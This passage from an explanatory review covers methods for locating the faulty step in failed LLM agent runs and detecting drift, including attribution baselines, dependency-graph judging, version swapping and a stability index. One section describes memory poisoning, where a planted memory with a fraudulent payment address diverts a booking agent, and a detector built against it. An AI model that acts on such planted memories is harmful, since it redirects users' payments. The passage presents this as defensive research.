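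SOAP comes from Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*. It deals with a problem described earlier, that the consequences of an error are often easier to notice than the error itself. The method takes the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads each step, and gives a higher suspicion score S to steps that fit common patterns less well. It then adds part of the suspicion from later steps to the earlier steps that they relied on:

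new score of step i = S_i + γB_i

B_i is the average suspicion of the later steps, weighted by the model's attention to step i when it read them. The setting γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of this average is added to step i's own score. Suppose an agent enters a wrong order number, which scores 0.6, and the run ends with a failed lookup, which scores 0.9. With γ = 0.5, the score for entering the order number rises to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.05. Nothing follows the failed lookup, so its score stays at 0.9, and the method identifies the order-number entry as the faulty step.

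SOAP needs a collection of failed runs but uses labels for individual steps only to choose its settings. Its step accuracy was 35.7% and 23.2% on two sets of TraceElephant runs. On the second set, an older method that used GPT-4o did better, at 28.3%.

Other researchers train models directly on labelled steps. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs to rank steps by how likely they are to be the source of a failure. They report step accuracy 5.65 percentage points higher than the best competing method on the algorithm-generated runs and 9.19 points higher on the hand-crafted ones.

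### Always naming the last step

A method can score well without using the content of the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always picks the last step. On three sets of simulated customer-service runs, the rule was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. It beat GPT-4o and every other method they tried on those runs.

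The rule did well because of how the researchers labelled the failures. In most failed runs the agent gave up, for example by passing the customer to a human. These runs contain no single harmful action, so the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, usually the last step, as the faulty one. GPT-4o often picked an earlier step as the cause and so got these runs wrong. When the researchers gave another model, Mistral-Small-24B, this labelling convention, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%, so most of its earlier errors came from a different definition of the faulty step.

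Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to count the failures that had a decisive step in a stricter sense, meaning a step that made success impossible. After each step of a failed run, they checked whether the correct actions could still bring the company's database to the right final state. Cancelling the wrong booking, for example, might rule that out. In a separate, larger set of runs, only 66 of 596 failures (11%) contained such a step.

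The other 530 failures also had causes, but this kind of replay can't show which step was to blame because the agent hadn't changed anything irreversibly. For example, if an agent misread a policy and gave up, correcting that mistake might have saved the run. The share of failures with a verifiable step was 87% for one set of telecoms tasks and 8% for a programming agent.

When Naagarajan and Streif went back to the first runs and kept only the 38 failures with a verifiable decisive step, the best simple rule was right 44% of the time, about the same as a random guess at 43%. (Guessing works fairly well here because many of the runs are very short.) The last step's high score therefore came from the labels for giving up. The researchers propose to report a method's *lift*:

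lift = the method's accuracy − the accuracy of the best simple rule

The simple rules always name the first, middle or last step as the faulty one. On the set where naming the last step is correct 96% of the time, a method with 90% accuracy does worse than that rule, with a lift of −6 points.

This criticism applies less to Who&When, where the faulty steps are more spread out. The best simple rule for the algorithm-generated runs is to always pick the first step, which is right 15.9% of the time. For the hand-crafted runs, it is to always pick the last step, which is right 12.1% of the time. The table compares these figures with published step accuracies that Naagarajan and Streif checked. "Above" means that a method beats the simple rule by too much to attribute to chance.

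| Method | Algorithm-generated systems | Hand-crafted system |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple rule | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| Best original Who&When method | 25.4%, unclear | 8.6%, unclear |
| RAFFLES | 51.6%, above | 27.6%, above |
| AgenTracer-8B | 42.9%, above | 20.7%, unclear |
| CORRECT | 38.1%, above | 17.2%, unclear |
| CHIEF | not checked | 29.3%, above |

Several methods have real skill at locating the faulty step, but the best original result on the hand-crafted system was lower than that of a rule that picks a step without reading anything. AgenTracer scored 42.9% when given the correct answer and 37.3% without it, and the second score is still clearly above the rule's.

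The audit does not include DeFA or SOAP. On the full dataset, a rule that names the first step of each algorithm-generated run and the last step of each hand-crafted run would be right about 15% of the time. DeFA's accuracy is roughly 38 points higher. SOAP beats the same rule by about 32 points on algorithm-generated runs and 22 points on hand-crafted ones. Always naming the second step is a stronger rule for algorithm-generated runs, with 26% accuracy, but both methods would still do much better.

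### From single failures to drift

A team could look for drift by running an attribution method on every failure and comparing how often it attributes failures to each component before and after the decline. Suppose the shop's agent has five components and fails 180 times in 1,000 runs, with 36 failures caused by each component. After an update, it fails 220 times in another 1,000 runs, and the search causes all 40 extra failures. The table shows how many failures three attribution methods would assign to the search and to the final check.

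| Attribution method | Search, before and after | Final check, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 36, then 76 | 36, then 36 |
| Right half the time, with errors spread evenly | 36, then 56 | 36, then 41 |
| Always names the last step | 0, then 0 | 180, then 220 |

A method that is right only half the time can still point to the search step. However, the number of failures it attributes to that step rises by only about twice the standard error, so the team would want more runs. Errors that always favour the same component do much more harm. If a method always named the last step, the team would conclude that the final check had got worse.

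There is some evidence that counting each agent's errors across many runs is more reliable than judging a single run. On the hand-crafted system, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often, even though they were poor at finding the faulty step. But that system had not changed, and finding an agent whose error rate has risen is a harder task that they did not test.

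### Scoring steps on a dependency graph

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *AgentEval*, come closer to testing drift localisation. Their tool, released in April 2026, draws a graph that links each step to the earlier steps whose outputs it used. An LLM judge then scores every step from 1 to 5. Apart from the plan, which it compares with the user's request, the judge scores each step on how well it used what it received. The tool handles a step with a failing score as follows:

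1. If none of the steps it directly relied on also failed, mark it as a root cause.
2. If any of them failed, treat the error as inherited from the one with the lowest score.

In the shop example, the judge might mark both the search and the order lookup as failed, because the search returned the gift-card policy and the lookup requested the wrong details. The lookup relied on the search, so the tool would identify the search as the root cause. If the judge did not mark the search as failed, the lookup would appear to be the root cause.

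On runs from three business workflows, the tool found the root cause 72% of the time, compared with 38% for the same judge without the graph. This is good evidence that the links between steps matter. Human experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. When the tool was wrong, its answer was usually only one step away from the root cause. On outside benchmarks its accuracy fell to between 52% and 61%, and the method is less suitable for systems with long loops or many agents working in parallel.

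Guo and colleagues also tested the tool's choices by replacing the named step's output with a correct one in 30 failed runs. The scores of later steps improved in 26 of them, which supports the tool's choices. But the judge assigned those scores, so the test does not show that the 26 tasks would have succeeded.

Guo and colleagues tested a tool that detects drift by running the same test cases on the old and new versions of a system and comparing the scores at each step. They simulated six kinds of update in each of three workflows, for a total of 18 cases. The tool detected 94% of the real declines, and 88% of its alarms were correct. With so few cases, a single different verdict could change either figure by several percentage points.

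The tool's results were less clear-cut in real use. During a four-month trial with 18 engineers, it raised 23 alarms. The teams judged eight genuine, 12 borderline and three false. In one case, staff had replaced a structured instruction with free-form text. The tool detected that the agent had become worse at filling in the details for account lookups, and the team reversed the change within hours. This is an example of drift localisation, though the team had made the change itself and could simply undo it.

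The median time to find a root cause fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes, but the first figure came from engineers' recollections and the second from system logs. Comparing versions also requires the judge to stay the same, which the team can check with the human-scored anchors described earlier.

### Swapping old and new versions

If a team has kept the old version of every component, it can test possible causes directly by putting one old component back into the new system, rerunning the same tasks and checking whether the success rate recovers. This resembles the image-caption study described earlier, except that an old version replaces the human correction.

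Components can affect each other, which makes the faulty step hard to locate. Suppose an update replaces the planner, the search and the writer, and success falls from 82% to 70%. The new planner writes shorter queries, and the new search handles short queries badly. The table gives made-up success rates for all eight combinations of old and new components.

| New components | Success rate |
|---|---|
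| None | 82% |
| Planner | 81% |
| Search | 83% |
| Writer | 80% |
| Planner and search | 72% |
| Planner and writer | 79% |
| Search and writer | 81% |
| All three | 70% |

If the team adds one new component at a time to the old system, the new writer appears to do the most harm, lowering the score by two points, and the new search appears to help. The three changes add up to a loss of two points, but the whole update lowers the score by 12. If the team instead starts with the new system and restores one old component at a time, the planner recovers 11 points, the search nine and the writer two, for a total of 22. Neither set of tests divides the loss correctly, because ten of the 12 points come from the combination of the new planner and the new search.

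The Shapley values introduced earlier assign six points of the loss to the planner, four to the search and two to the writer. These add up to 12, but the four points for the search could mislead someone who doesn't know that the new search works better with the old planner. The full table is more useful for choosing a repair. The team could restore either the old planner or the old search, or tell the new planner to write longer queries.

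Testing every combination of old and new versions of three components takes eight tests, and the number doubles with each further component. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 82% to 80% at the 5% significance level, the team would need about 6,000 runs of each version, but about 275 would be enough for a fall from 82% to 72%. Using the same tasks for both versions can reduce these numbers. A sensible shortcut is to restore each old component separately, then test combinations of those that make the most difference.

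Running a single component on recorded inputs uses even fewer resources, but the team has to choose the right recordings. The new search would look fine on queries recorded before the update, because none of them are short, but it would do worse than the old search on queries recorded after the update, which would reveal the problem. The team should therefore run both versions on both sets of recordings.

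A recording stops being useful once a new component acts differently from the old one, because the recording has no results for queries the old one didn't make. From that point the team has to run the rest of the chain live, preferably on a test copy of the shop to avoid issuing refunds twice. The team also has to rerun the unchanged system for comparison, since some failed runs succeed on a second attempt by chance. An old hosted model may no longer be available. None of the benchmarks described above measures how accurately version swaps locate drift.

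### Testing one memory at a time

The same kind of replay can test an agent's memory. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) uses "memory drift" to mean a planted or misleading memory that diverts an agent from its task. This is narrower than the gradual ageing of memory described earlier, but the method for finding the cause could apply to both.

Suppose an agent retrieves four memories before it acts. DriftGuard rewrites one to remove anything suspicious while keeping the rest, then continues the run from the same point with and without the rewrite. It records whether the agent's next action changed, whether a harmful action disappeared and whether a failed task succeeded. It repeats each comparison three times and takes the majority result, then does the same for the other memories.

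Pan and colleagues give the example of an agent that books flights. One of its memories looks suspicious but has no effect, while another looks routine but contains a fraudulent payment address. Only rewriting the second one prevents the harm, so checking only the memories' wording could easily pick out the wrong one.

These replays take too long to run while a customer waits. Pan and colleagues therefore use them in advance to train a smaller model, which predicts the effect of each memory before the agent acts. Its AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 across three benchmarks and three agent models, and it did better than larger models prompted to make the same prediction.

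Even so, many of its warnings would be false, because harmful memories are rare. In one of the harder tests, about 41 of every 1,000 memories were harmful. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of harmless memories, the model would flag 23 of the 41 harmful memories and 96 harmless ones, so only about one warning in five would be correct.

Replacing one memory at a time can also miss a cause that appears twice. If two memories both contain last year's refund policy, the agent may give the same wrong answer after the method corrects only one of them, so neither looks responsible. The team would have to correct both at once, which again raises the problem of too many combinations. Pan and colleagues tested deliberately planted memories, so it isn't clear how well their trained model would detect memories that have gone out of date.

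### The Agent Stability Index

Another approach is to watch for changes in how agents behave. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures into one number:

ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B

Each letter is the average of three measures on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change:

- C is the consistency of answers, reasoning and confidence.
- T covers which tools the agents use, in what order and with what arguments.
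- I covers how well the agents agree, hand over work and keep to their roles.
- B covers answer length, new kinds of error and how often people have to step in.

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index signals drift if it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

In a simulation of 847 workflows, Rath reports that task success fell from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones, and that detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions. The labels for correct answers also came from the simulation. The results therefore depend on Rath's assumptions about how agents change, and they are not evidence about real agents, including how common drift is or whether the index would detect it in a working system.

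Because the formula averages 12 measures, it can also miss a failure confined to one component. If an agent starts with a perfect score and begins calling its tools with completely different arguments, one measure falls from 1 to 0, but the index falls only to 0.92. If all three tool measures fall to 0, the index is exactly 0.75, which is still not low enough to signal drift.

The index can also fall when nothing is wrong, since a better model may use different tools or write shorter answers. A single number also can't show where a change began, so the 12 separate measures would be more helpful for that. For instance, if the tool arguments were all that had changed, staff could start by checking the step that writes them and its inputs.
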